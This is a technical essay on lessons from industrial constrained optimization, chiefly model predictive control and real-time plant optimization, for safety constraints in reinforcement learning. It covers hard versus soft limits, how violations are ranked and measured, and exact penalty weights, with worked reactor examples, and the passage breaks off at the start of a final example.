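# Lessons from industrial constrained optimization for safety constraints in learning

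## What process engineers and reinforcement learners mean by a constraint

Constrained optimization is the search for the best value of some quantity, the objective, among choices that satisfy stated conditions, the constraints. Biegler (2009) reported that chemical engineers had used nonlinear programming, the branch that allows curved functions, in process optimization for almost fifty years, and had optimized running plants for about twenty-five. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves its choices by trial and error against a numerical reward, has its own version of the problem, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes. The two formulations look nearly identical, but engineers and RL researchers start with very different knowledge of their problems, which affects which techniques from one field can be used in the other.

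### A plant as an optimization problem

A process engineer starts from a flowsheet, which is a diagram of the units in a plant, such as reactors and distillation columns, and the streams that connect them. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) uses a small flowsheet, with seven units and thirteen streams, for making vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. Ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid go into a reactor, a series of separators splits the output, and two recycle streams carry unreacted material back to the start. The engineer can choose the three feed rates, the two recycle fractions and the reactor temperature. The objective is profit, meaning revenue from vinyl acetate minus the cost of the feeds and of handling the recycled and purged streams. The choices involve trade-offs. More feed shortens the time the gas spends in the reactor and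 lowers the yield, while more gas recycle raises both the yield and the energy bill.

Some of the constraints are balance equations, which keep account of mass and energy. Take a stirred tank in which a substance A turns into B, one of the simulated plants that Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, built for testing RL. At steady state the balance on A is

$$\frac{q}{V}\,(C_{A,\text{in}} - C_A) \;-\; k\,e^{-E/RT}\,C_A \;=\; 0,$$

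that is, what flows in, less what flows out, less what reacts, comes to nothing. Here $q$ is the flow, $V$ the volume, $C_{A,\text{in}}$ and $C_A$ the concentrations of A in the feed and in the tank, and $T$ the temperature; $k$, $E$ and $R$ are constants. Temperature sits inside an exponential, so a few degrees can change the reaction rate a good deal. Engineers write such equations as equality constraints, $h(x) = 0$.

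The rest are operating limits, which engineers write as inequalities, $g(x) \le 0$. *Continuous Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Manca, describes a waste-to-energy plant with sixteen adjustable flows and speeds and many limits on these settings and their results. The law caps hydrogen chloride, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia at the stack and sets a minimum temperature in the afterburner. The process imposes other limits, including a maximum pressure drop across each drum of the furnace and an allowed range for steam output. In Manca's formulation, the optimizer must bring the plant within all these limits before it improves anything, even if doing so lowers profit.

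A real plant can exceed an emission limit at any time, but only a bad model of the plant can violate a mass balance. The notation hides this difference between limits and equations.

### Design, real-time optimization and predictive control

The same plant poses different optimization problems at different times. Before it is built, designers choose both the equipment and the operating conditions, so the objective must include investment as well as running costs. One of Manca's exercises asks for the cheapest closed cylindrical vessel of a given volume. The volume requirement is an equality constraint that leaves one dimension free. If the ends are flat and the wall has uniform thickness, the vessel that needs the least metal has a length equal to its diameter. After the vessel is built, its diameter is fixed and only running costs remain to be optimized.

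In real-time optimization (RTO), a computer fits a steady-state model of an existing plant to recent measurements, solves for the most profitable operating point and sends it to the controllers as setpoints, the target values they hold. An ethylene plant at Daesan in South Korea repeated this cycle about every four hours in the mid-1990s. *Real-time optimization boosts capacity of Korean olefins plant* (Yoon, Dasgupta and Mijares, 1996) reports that the plant's model had 64,000 equations and the optimization problem had about 30 degrees of freedom, the quantities still open to choice once the equations have fixed the others. Operators had fifteen minutes to review the new setpoints and could reject them. Two decades later the scale was similar. One of the two Brazilian refinery systems in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) had a model of roughly 100,000 equations.

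Between the setpoints and the valves there is often a layer of model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of how the plant moves over time to plan the next $N$ adjustments. It carries out the first one, measures the plant and plans again:

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = F(x_k,u_k), \;\; g(x_k) \le 0 .$$

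The state $x_k$ holds the temperatures and concentrations at step $k$, $u_k$ is the adjustment, $F$ is the model, and $\ell$ is usually the squared distance from the setpoint plus a penalty for abrupt moves. For the stirred tank, Bloor and colleagues' controller plans 17 steps ahead, or about seven minutes. The optimization problem includes the limits directly, so the controller rejects a plan now if the model predicts that it would overheat the tank three steps later.

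Accounts conflict on how widely industry uses these methods. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* describes RTO as widely used in petrochemicals. Sigurd Skogestad, a process control researcher in Trondheim, writes in his 2025 lecture slides *Part 2. Decomposition and optimal operation* that plants rarely use RTO, and that MPC, though established in refining and petrochemicals, has spread much less than people expected around 1990. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022), in *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, attribute RTO's limited use to the cost of a good model, the need to wait for the plant to settle before each update, and a shortage of specialists to maintain the software, which companies then often switch off. Industrial experience is deep, but much of it comes from refineries and petrochemical plants with money for modelling.

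### What a solution looks like

Without the chemistry, the steady-state problems above all take the form

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0, \quad h_j(x) = 0 .$$

Maximizing profit is equivalent to minimizing its negative. A point is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. A constraint is active at a point $x$ if $x$ lies exactly on its limit, where $g_i(x) = 0$.

William Karush, and later Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, worked out conditions that an optimal point $x^*$ must meet. They attach a number to each constraint, its Lagrange multiplier: $\lambda_i$ for a limit and $\nu_j$ for an equation. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are then:

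- $\nabla f(x^*) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x^*) + \sum_j \nu_j \nabla h_j(x^*) = 0$. The slope of the objective and the weighted slopes of the constraints cancel, so no small move that respects the constraints improves the objective to first order.
- $g_i(x^*) \le 0$ and $h_j(x^*) = 0$. The point is feasible.
- $\lambda_i \ge 0$. A limit can only push the solution back towards the permitted side.
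- $\lambda_i\, g_i(x^*) = 0$. A limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

The conditions require a regularity assumption, for instance that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. Most plant models are nonconvex, so a point can satisfy all four conditions and still be a mediocre local optimum, or not an optimum at all. If $f$ and the $g_i$ are convex and the $h_j$ are linear, any point that satisfies the conditions is a global solution.

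Practitioners rely on the last condition because it means only the active limits affect the answer locally. Skogestad remarks that a good engineer can often guess which limits those are. If the best operating point has the reactor at its maximum temperature, he argues, a simple feedback controller can adjust the cooling to hold it there, without a detailed energy model to calculate the right amount. Guessing doesn't help if the optimum lies in the interior. Dake and colleagues include a minimum production rate in their vinyl acetate problem but then set it to zero, and the most profitable point, with the reactor at about 427 K, is not at any operating limit. The multipliers on the limits are all zero there, and finding the point depends entirely on modeling the trade-offs correctly.

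### One reactor, one limit

A one-variable example shows the conditions at work. Let $x$ be the temperature of a reactor above some reference, in tens of degrees. The loss is $(x-3)^2$, so the reactor would run best at $x = 3$, thirty degrees above the reference. The equipment tolerates only twenty, so the limit is $x \le 2$, or $g(x) = x - 2 \le 0$. The first KKT condition reads

$$2(x-3) + \lambda = 0 .$$

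If the limit were inactive, then $\lambda = 0$ and $x = 3$, which breaks the limit. So the limit must be active, which means $x = 2$, and the equation gives $\lambda = 2$. The loss at the solution is 1.

The multiplier is a price because it gives the rate at which relaxing the limit reduces the best achievable loss. Moving the limit from 2 to $2 + \varepsilon$ changes that loss to $(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, which at first falls at a rate of 2, the value of $\lambda$. If one unit of loss costs 100 dollars an hour, raising the limit by one degree ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) should save 20 dollars an hour at that rate, and it actually saves 19. Raising the limit by ten degrees should save 200 but saves only 100, and raising it further saves nothing more, since the reactor has reached the temperature where it runs best. The multiplier is therefore accurate only for small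 changes. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad use multipliers in this way to tell which limits a plant has to control tightly, because staying clear of a limit with a large multiplier is expensive.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

At each step $t$ of an RL problem, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the learning program takes an action $a_t$, and a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ follows. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For the stirred tank, the state would be the concentration and temperature, the action would be the temperature of the cooling water, and the reward would be the negative of the loss. The goal in ordinary RL is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

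A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs $c_i(s,a)$, each with a budget $d_i$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i .$$

The word "cost" can mislead, because control engineers commonly use it for the quantity they minimize, whereas in a CMDP it is the constrained quantity and the reward is the objective. Otherwise, a CMDP is the general problem with $\pi$ in place of $x$ and expected cost minus budget in place of $g$. Kushwaha and colleagues also interpret its multipliers as prices. The balance equations no longer appear explicitly, because the environment's transitions obey its physics by definition.

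The expectation in the CMDP's constraint matters, though, because it allows a policy to exceed the engineer's limit in some or even all batches. Suppose the reactor in the example runs one batch per episode, and the policy may choose $x$ at random. If a batch costs 1 when $x$ is above 2 and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.1, the best policy runs one batch in ten at $x = 3$ and the rest at $x = 2$. It satisfies the CMDP while overheating a tenth of the batches, and its average loss is 0.9, compared with 1 for always respecting the limit. If the cost is instead the size of the excess, $\max(0, x-2)$, with a budget of 0.5, the best policy is to run every batch at $x = 2.5$, which is five degrees too hot. Either constraint is equivalent to the engineer's $x \le 2$ only when the budget is zero.

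The first of these policies also illustrates a result of Altman's, which Kushwaha and colleagues cite, that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomize. They distinguish the standard form from constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, where one violation can ruin the hardware. For chemical plants, Bloor and colleagues use a chance constraint, which falls in between and requires each limit to hold at each time step with at least a stated probability. "The policy satisfies the constraint" can therefore mean quite different things for the equipment, depending on the type of constraint.

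### What each side has to work with

The formulas match more closely than the working conditions do.

| | Plant optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Engineers write it and fit it to plant data | The algorithm often has none; a simulator or the real system returns outcomes |
| Free variables | Often tens, after the equations fix the rest | All the weights of a neural network |
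| Gradients | Exact for the model | Noisy estimates from sampled episodes |
| Constraint | Sensors measure it, the model predicts it | The environment returns a cost, or a network learns one |

The term "model-free" somewhat overstates RL's independence from models. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that many successful "model-free" applications train in a simulator, which is a model that the algorithm can run but cannot inspect. An MPC controller needs equations it can solve while operating, and most derivative-based solvers need those equations to be smooth, whereas a simulator for RL can be as complex as its builders like. In the head-to-head studies the survey collected, MPC mostly did better where a good model existed, by under 4% in two studies and by 16% in a third. RL did better in some cases with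 poor models, though the MPC controllers in those cases had no protection against model error. The survey rates constraint handling as inherent to MPC and hard to achieve in RL, and it describes safe RL policies as prone to either being too cautious or violating constraints.

A plant model, like a policy network, has tens of thousands of variables, but its equations determine all but a few dozen. Each of those few dozen has a physical meaning and an upper and lower bound. A policy network has no such equations. Two hidden layers of 256 units are connected by over 65,000 weights, all free, and no single weight corresponds to a quantity, such as temperature, that an engineer could limit.

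The fields also differ in how they obtain gradients. Differentiating a plant model gives the exact gradient of every constraint in the model, so a solver can check the KKT conditions numerically and stop when they hold to within a tolerance, though they may not hold for the real plant. An RL algorithm estimates gradients from a batch of episodes and can miss a constraint entirely by chance. If a policy violates a limit in one episode out of a hundred, a batch of fifty episodes will contain no violations about 60% of the time, and the next training step will have no evidence of the problem. Reiter and colleagues also identify rare, large deviations as especially hard for RL to learn from.

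The last row of the table matters most for what RL can borrow. A thermometer in the reactor shows whether the real temperature is within its limit, whatever the model predicts. RL in a simulator is checked against a simulated limit instead. Even where the cost of each step is observable, the algorithm often has to learn a cost critic, which estimates the total cost still to come under the current policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. Developers can train another network, a cost model, in the same way on judgements of harm and put a budget on its output, in which case even the limit is learned.

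## Deciding which limits are hard, which are soft and which yield first

The notation $g(x) \le 0$ does not distinguish between a legal emission cap, a preferred temperature band and the fully open position of a valve. Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, separate physical constraints from operating constraints. The valve limit is physical because no valve opens beyond 100%, whatever the optimizer computes. A temperature band that favours the profitable reaction is an operating constraint because the operators chose it and can give it up if holding it would endanger the plant. Whoever sets up the controller has to use this distinction to decide which constraints are hard, meaning the optimizer may never violate them, and which are soft, meaning it may violate them at a specified penalty.

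### Hard inputs, soft outputs

In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) compared the MPC products vendors sold around 1999. All of them let the user set hard limits on the inputs (the valve positions and other settings that the controller adjusts) and on how fast those inputs may change. Limits on outputs, such as temperatures and compositions, were nearly always soft when the controller planned its moves. Three products offered hard output limits as an option, and Qin and Badgwell explain the risks of using them.

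The split exists because a controller sets its own inputs, but disturbances also affect the outputs. Suppose a reactor is at 198 °C with a limit of 200, and a surge in the feed will add 5 degrees before the next step. If opening the cooling valve as fast as possible removes only 2 degrees, the reactor will reach 201 whatever the controller does. If the limit is hard, the optimization problem has no solution, and the controller has no move to send. QDMC, an MPC algorithm that Shell engineers presented in 1983, wrote the limits systematically into a quadratic program but, as Qin and Badgwell note, had no clear way to recover when a disturbance made that program infeasible.

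The usual remedy is to add a slack variable $s_{i,k}$ for each output limit $i$ at each future step $k$, and to charge for it in the objective:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; \sum_k \Big[\ell(x_k,u_k) + \sum_i w_i\, s_{i,k}^2\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k),\quad g_i(x_k)\le s_{i,k},\quad s_{i,k}\ge 0,\quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max},\quad |u_k-u_{k-1}|\le \Delta_{\max}.$$

When the plant can stay within its limits without much loss in the rest of the objective, the slacks are zero or close to it. In the overheating reactor, the solver sets the slack for the next step to 1, opens the valve as fast as it will go and plans to bring the temperature back below 200. The weights $w_i$ set how heavily each violation is penalized, and how large they must be depends on the form of the penalty. The model equation gets no slack, since relaxing it would let the controller make plans that the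 plant can't physically follow.

Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure*, soften even the limits on later inputs. They keep input limits hard only for the first move, because the controller sends only that move to the actuators before it plans again. The optimization problem then always has a solution, provided the horizon is long enough for the inputs to steer the plant to a steady state.

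Hard input limits can still conflict with each other. Suppose the software may not set a valve above 60% or move it by more than 5 points per step, and an operator has opened it by hand to 80%. The next position must be at most 60% and at least 75%, so no plan can satisfy both limits. MathWorks' *Specifying constraints*, a guide to current commercial MPC software, advises softening one of the two limits in such cases. It also recommends softening every output limit and leaving out any that the application does not need, so the practice that Qin and Badgwell recorded has changed little.

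A hard limit constrains only the optimizer's plan, though. MathWorks notes that disturbances and prediction errors can still push the plant past a limit that the plan satisfies.

### How a hard output limit can destabilize a plant

Output limits can also make the closed loop unstable, which is harder to notice than infeasibility. De Oliveira and Biegler (1994), in *Constraint handing and stability properties of model‐predictive control*, found that an active output limit adds feedback terms to the controller, and that with certain combinations of active limits these terms make the closed loop unstable, whatever the tuning.

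A small example shows how this can happen. Let $u_k$ be a heating setting and let the temperature that follows be

$$y_k = 2u_{k-1} - u_k .$$

Raising the setting by one first lowers the temperature by one degree, then leaves it one degree above where it began. Engineers call this inverse response, and they call plants that behave this way "nonminimum phase". Suppose the plant is running steadily at $u = 3$ and $y = 3$ when the operators lower the temperature limit to 1. If the limit is hard, every move must satisfy $2u_{k-1} - u_k \le 1$, so the controller has to raise the setting to at least 5, then 9, then 17. The temperature stays at exactly 1 throughout, so an operator watching only the temperature would see nothing wrong. If the setting can go no higher than 20, no move can satisfy the limit at the next step, and with the setting held at 20 the temperature climbs to 14 and then to 20.

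No choice of weights in the objective prevents this, because the limit alone determines each move. Stopping it requires lowering the setting to 1 at once and accepting a single step at 5 degrees, which a hard limit forbids. Qin and Badgwell warn that hard output limits can cause the same instability on nonminimum-phase plants.

De Oliveira and Biegler solved this problem by softening the output limits. They compared several penalties and found that an exact penalty, which gives the true constrained solution at a finite weight, left the controller with the same stability characteristics as one without the limits. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, explain that exact penalties preserve the stability of the hard-constrained controller wherever its problem has a solution. Outside that region, standard softening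 still produces a plan, but there is no general guarantee that the plant will settle. For plants that are unstable without control, Zeilinger and colleagues restore the guarantee by limiting how far the end of the plan can be from a steady state. Softening removes one cause of instability, but an unstable plant still needs its own stability analysis.

### Which limit yields first

When every output limit is soft and a conflict arises, all of them are violated a little, in proportions that depend on the weights. Operators often prefer to keep the important limits intact and sacrifice the minor ones. Qin and Badgwell describe products that did this by ranking. PFC and HIECON ranked their hard output limits and dropped the lowest-ranked ones when the problem became infeasible. DMC-plus ranked the outputs themselves. It optimized the most important ones first, fixed their predicted paths with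 equality constraints, and used the remaining freedom to optimize the next rank.

Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, relax each limit by the least amount that its rank allows, because dropping a limit gives up more than necessary. They list the violations in order of importance and find the lexicographic minimum by making the first violation as small as possible, then the second without worsening the first, and so on. Unlike ordinary soft constraints, these limits stay hard unless the full set of hard constraints has no solution.

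They tried this in simulation on a fractionator, a refinery column that separates gasoline from diesel, with nine ranks of limits. The two vapour temperatures that govern product quality ranked first, and some valve positions ranked last. The top vapour temperature had a relaxable upper limit of 107.5 °C and an absolute one of 108 °C, so the controller could relax the limit by at most half a degree. After a disturbance, the plan violated limits of ranks two, three and nine, but within a minute the controller could satisfy every limit again.

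Weights can reproduce a ranking exactly without each rank having a much larger weight than the one below it. In the weights Vada and colleagues computed to do this, rank one needed only the minimum weight of 1, while rank two had a weight of about 114 and rank three about 63. The right weights depend on how the plant's limits interact, so an engineer is unlikely to guess them. Vada and colleagues doubt that hand-picked weights can reproduce a strict ranking from every starting state.

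A strict ranking can allow a large violation of a lower-ranked limit in exchange for a tiny improvement in a higher-ranked one. In their illustration of the definition, violations of (0.10, 0.01, 10000) count as better than (0.10, 0.011, 0) because the second entry is smaller by 0.001. A ranking therefore suits limits that nobody would trade against each other, such as an alarm limit and a preferred energy use. Two product specifications with comparable penalties should be weighted instead.

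Whether a violation is temporary also matters. MPC software usually solves for a steady target first and then plans the path towards it. Three of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey softened output limits in both calculations. Rawlings (1999), in *Tutorial*, accepts softening along the path, where violations are temporary, but objects to it in the target, because the controller would then steer towards a permanent violation. He prefers that the software report an exception, since the plant can no longer compensate for the disturbance. His argument is persuasive for any limit that matters, although the controller still needs a fallback move while someone responds to the exception.

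### The shortest violation and the smallest

Even with a single limit, "violate it as little as possible" is ambiguous. The same inverse-response plant illustrates this. It again starts at $u = 3$ and $y = 3$, but the limit is now 1 and is soft.

| Plan for the setting | Degrees over the limit at each step | Peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to 1 at once | 4, then 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Halve the distance to 1 at each step | 3, 1.5, 0.75, … | 3 | 6 |
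| Stay at 3 | 2, 2, 2, … | 2 | grows forever |

Dropping at once gives the shortest violation and the smallest total violation, but the highest peak. The gradual plan minimizes the sum of squared violations. Staying put has the lowest peak, because every move towards the limit first takes the temperature further past it, so a controller that minimized only the peak would never bring the plant back within it.

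In 1995, Zheng and Morari proposed penalizing the largest violation over the horizon. *Robust Output-Feedback MPC with Soft State Constraints* (Løvaas, Seron and Goodwin) cites a 1999 demonstration by Scokaert and Rawlings that this can perform poorly and be hard to tune, especially on nonminimum-phase plants. Scokaert and Rawlings instead penalized the violations at all steps. Hovd and Braatz (2004), in *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights*, kept the peak penalty but varied its weight along the horizon, which reduced the violations on two nonminimum-phase plants. MathWorks similarly suggests leaving an output unconstrained for the first few steps, or starting with a loose limit and tightening it later in the horizon.

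Afonso and Galvão describe a search that directly minimizes how long the state limits are violated. The controller first solves the problem without those limits and finds the step from which the plan satisfies them all. It then imposes the limits from one step earlier, solves again, and repeats until no solution exists, keeping the last plan that worked. In their simulation of a frictionless vehicle that starts outside its permitted position, this brought the vehicle within its limits sooner than a quadratic penalty did. The search does not limit the size of the violation in the meantime, so Scokaert and Rawlings proposed a version that minimizes duration first and the peak violation second.

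The way a violation is measured should depend on the damage it causes. If a relief valve opens at a certain pressure, the peak pressure matters, and brief excursions that stay below that point may be harmless. If heat gradually ages a catalyst, the total exposure matters more than the peak.

### The same choice in reinforcement learning

In RL, limits on actions are as easy to make hard as limits on valves are in MPC, because the program can clip whatever the policy outputs. PFC, one of the industrial controllers, likewise solved the problem without input limits and then clipped the answer. Qin and Badgwell note that such a solution generally fails the KKT conditions and loses some performance, though usually an acceptable amount. Limits on states are more difficult to enforce because the policy only partly controls the states, as in a plant. The designer can give these limits the standard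 CMDP budget, require them to hold in every state, or use a chance constraint.

Suppose the cost of a reactor batch is its degree-minutes above the temperature limit, and the budget is an average of 10 per batch. Policy A runs every batch three degrees too hot for three minutes, at a cost of 9. Policy B runs one batch in 100 at 40 degrees over the limit for 20 minutes, at a cost of 800, and keeps the rest within the limit.

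| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 10 | met (9) | met (8) |
| No excess in at least 95% of batches | not met (0%) | met (99%) |
| No excess in any state | not met | not met |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of batches at most 20 | met (9) | not met (160) |

Policy B meets the expected budget by a wider margin than A and also passes the chance constraint, though one batch in a hundred may wreck the reactor. A chance constraint limits how often violations happen but not how bad they are. Requiring the limit to hold in every state rules out both policies. If random disturbances can always push the reactor over the limit, this requirement rules out every policy, just as a hard output limit leaves MPC without a feasible plan. Only the constraint in the last row, a budget on the average of the worst cases, distinguishes A from B as a plant manager would.

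A discounted constraint can allow a disaster that is certain to happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 800 at step 500 counts as only 5.3, so a policy that incurs it in every episode can still meet a discounted budget of 10. The strictness of a chance constraint also depends on the period it covers. If each step has an independent 1% risk of violation, about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one. Limiting the risk to 0.01% per step keeps the risk for the whole episode at or below 1%, whether or not the steps are independent.

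Control theory also uses averaged budgets. *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation* (Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues, 2013) keeps input constraints hard and limits the average amount by which the states violate their constraints over time. The designer chooses the loss function that measures a violation and can gradually reduce the weight of old violations in the average. An RL designer can make the same choices. Suppose the loss were the square of the temperature excess, summed over the minutes. A batch with a violation would then score 27 under A and 32,000 under B. Averaged over all batches, A would score 27 and B 320, so only A would meet a budget of 30.

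With an exact penalty, the controller uses slack only when the plant cannot stay within the limit, whereas a policy that maximizes reward uses its budget in ordinary operation whenever incurring more cost increases reward. A positive CMDP budget therefore resembles the softened steady-state target that Rawlings objected to, since in both cases the optimizer plans the violation.

### Sorting requirements from preferences

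The following order of questions works for a plant or a policy.

1. What does a violation do, at 1% over the limit and at 10%, for a second and for an hour? Damage that begins abruptly at some point indicates a requirement. A loss that grows smoothly, such as extra energy use, is a preference, and someone should put a price on it.
2. Can the optimizer guarantee the limit through its own actions? If so, make it hard. If disturbances can break it, a hard constraint adds no guarantee and may leave no plan. It is better to put a soft limit inside the true one, as the fractionator had at 107.5 °C, and to give a genuine safety requirement separate protection outside the optimizer.
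3. Do the hard constraints have a common solution from every state that could plausibly occur, including the states that manual operation leaves behind?
4. For each pair of soft limits, would any violation of the lesser one be acceptable to avoid a tiny violation of the greater? Rank the pair if the answer is yes, and weight it otherwise.
5. Does the harm depend on the peak, the duration or the total, and does the requirement apply to each state, each episode or the average?
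6. Who gets the alarm if a soft limit stays broken?

A wrong choice usually shows in the records. Frequent infeasibility, or inputs that swing towards their stops while the output sits exactly on its limit, suggests that a hard constraint should be soft. So does an RL policy that avoids every violation by doing almost nothing. If slack stays above zero even in routine operation, either the penalty on slack is too low or the plant cannot meet the limit at all. MathWorks warns that impossible output limits can cause unexpected behaviour even when they are soft. In RL, the distribution of cost across episodes is more informative than the average. If a few episodes account for most of the total, the budget applies to the wrong statistic, even if the policy meets it comfortably.

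## Choosing a penalty and its weight

A soft limit needs a price for violations, and the formula for that price matters as much as its size. Authors use the word "penalty" for at least three formulas. For a loss $f(x)$ and a single limit $g(x) \le 0$, these are:

- the weighted sum, $f(x) + c\,g(x)$;
- the quadratic penalty, $f(x) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\max(0, g(x))^2$;
- the exact penalty, $f(x) + \rho\,\max(0, g(x))$.

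The weighted sum includes $g(x)$ even where it is negative, so moving further inside the limit keeps lowering the total. The other two formulas add nothing inside the limit. Machine-learning papers call the function $\max(0,\cdot)$ a rectifier, or ReLU.

### Three formulas for one reactor

The reactor from the first section has a loss of $(x-3)^2$, a limit of $x \le 2$ and a multiplier of 2, with $x$ in tens of degrees. The best permitted temperature is $x = 2$. Each formula puts the reactor at a different temperature:

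| Weight | Weighted sum | Quadratic penalty | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 20 | −7 | 2.09 | 2 |

Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives $x = 3 - c/2$. This gives the correct answer, $x = 2$, only when $c$ equals the multiplier, 2, which an engineer normally learns by solving the constrained problem. For a given $c$, the limit doesn't affect the answer, because $c(x-2)$ differs from $cx$ only by a constant. If new equipment raised the limit to 2.5, a weighted sum with $c = 2$ would still keep the reactor at 2.

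The quadratic penalty gives $x = 2 + 2/(2+\rho)$, which exceeds the limit at every finite weight. The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty, while the loss is still falling at a rate of 2. Bringing $x$ within a tenth of a degree of the limit takes a weight of 198. The MPC formulation in the previous section squares its slack variables and so has the same flaw: when a limit is active, the plans slightly exceed it even if the plant could stay inside.

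The exact penalty adds $\rho$ per unit of violation, however small the violation is. If $\rho$ is at least 2, this offsets the reduction in loss and the reactor stays at 2. If $\rho$ is smaller, the reactor settles at $3 - \rho/2$, as with the weighted sum.

### How large an exact penalty has to be

The threshold of 2 is the multiplier on the reactor's limit, and the same rule holds for many limits at once. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) brought the rule to MPC. *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu and Braatz, 2024) states that if the hard-constrained problem has a solution, the penalized problem has the same one whenever the weight exceeds the dual norm of the multipliers.

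The penalty weight must exceed a norm of the multipliers, and which norm depends on how the penalty combines the violations. The threshold is the largest multiplier if the penalty adds up the violations, and the sum of the multipliers if it counts only the largest violation. For two limits with multipliers 2 and 5, the thresholds are 5 and 7, respectively.

The proof for the added-up version is short. Let $x^*$ be the constrained solution, $\lambda_i$ its multipliers, and $g_i^+ = \max(0, g_i)$. For any $x$,

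$$f(x) + \rho\sum_i g_i^+(x) \;\ge\; f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i^+(x) \;\ge\; f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i(x) \;\ge\; f(x^*) + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i(x^*) \;=\; f(x^*).$$

The first inequality uses $\rho \ge \lambda_i$, and the second holds because rectifying a number never lowers it. The final equality is the KKT condition that a limit that is not reached at $x^*$ has a multiplier of zero. The third inequality is the hardest to satisfy because it requires $x^*$ to minimize the Lagrangian, $f + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, over all $x$. Linear MPC meets this requirement because its objective is a convex quadratic and its limits are linear, but many nonconvex problems do not.

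The weight should be strictly above the threshold, because other points can tie with $x^*$ at the threshold. If the reactor's loss were $-2x$, every temperature from 2 upwards would have a penalized loss of $-4$ at the threshold weight of 2.

A controller solves a new problem at every step, and the multipliers change with the plant's state, so a fixed weight has to exceed the largest multiplier any state could produce. Kerrigan and Maciejowski's method finds a lower bound for the weight by solving a sequence of linear programs over a chosen range of states. Wu and Braatz find this method complicated and suggest tuning the weight like any other controller setting.

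Wu and Braatz rewrite the penalized problem so that the unknowns are the multipliers and the weight appears only as a cap, $0 \le \lambda_i \le \rho_i$. The cap has no effect if enforcing a limit takes a multiplier below it, but otherwise the limit is violated. They soften valve limits as well as output limits, and give the valve limits larger weights so that the output limits are violated first.

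### What too large a weight does to a controller

Under this theorem, any weight above the threshold is equally good, but only for the optimization problem at a single step. The theorem doesn't show that a huge weight is safe for the controller over time. A controller whose penalty reproduces the hard-constrained solution also has the faults of a hard constraint.

The inverse-response plant from the previous section shows how. Its temperature is $y_k = 2u_{k-1} - u_k$, it starts at $u = 3$, and the limit is 1. Suppose a controller plans only one move ahead and minimizes

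$$(u_k - 1)^2 + \rho\max(0,\, y_k - 1).$$

Without the penalty, the controller sets $u = 1$ immediately, and the temperature meets the limit from the second step on. With a weight of 2, it sets $u = 2$, and the temperature settles at 2, one degree over the limit. With a weight of 20, it sets $u$ to 5, then 9, then 11. The temperature is 1 for two steps, then 7, and then stays at 11.

In general this controller settles $\rho/2$ degrees above the limit, so raising the weight to remove the violation makes it worse. A finite weight keeps the setting from growing forever, which agrees with de Oliveira and Biegler's finding that exact penalties preserve stability. But a stable plant can still settle well outside its limits. Planning two moves ahead cuts the final violation to $\rho/10$, so here a longer horizon helps more than any change of weight.

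The exact penalty also has a kink at the constraint limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to $\rho$. MPC software can avoid the resulting numerical trouble by penalizing a slack variable instead, which turns the problem into an ordinary quadratic program. RL algorithms usually follow the gradient of the penalized objective directly, so they have to step across the kink.

### A problem that no weighted sum can solve

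For the reactor, a weighted sum at least works at one value of its coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a one-variable problem in which it never works:

$$\min_{x \in [0,\pi/2]} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

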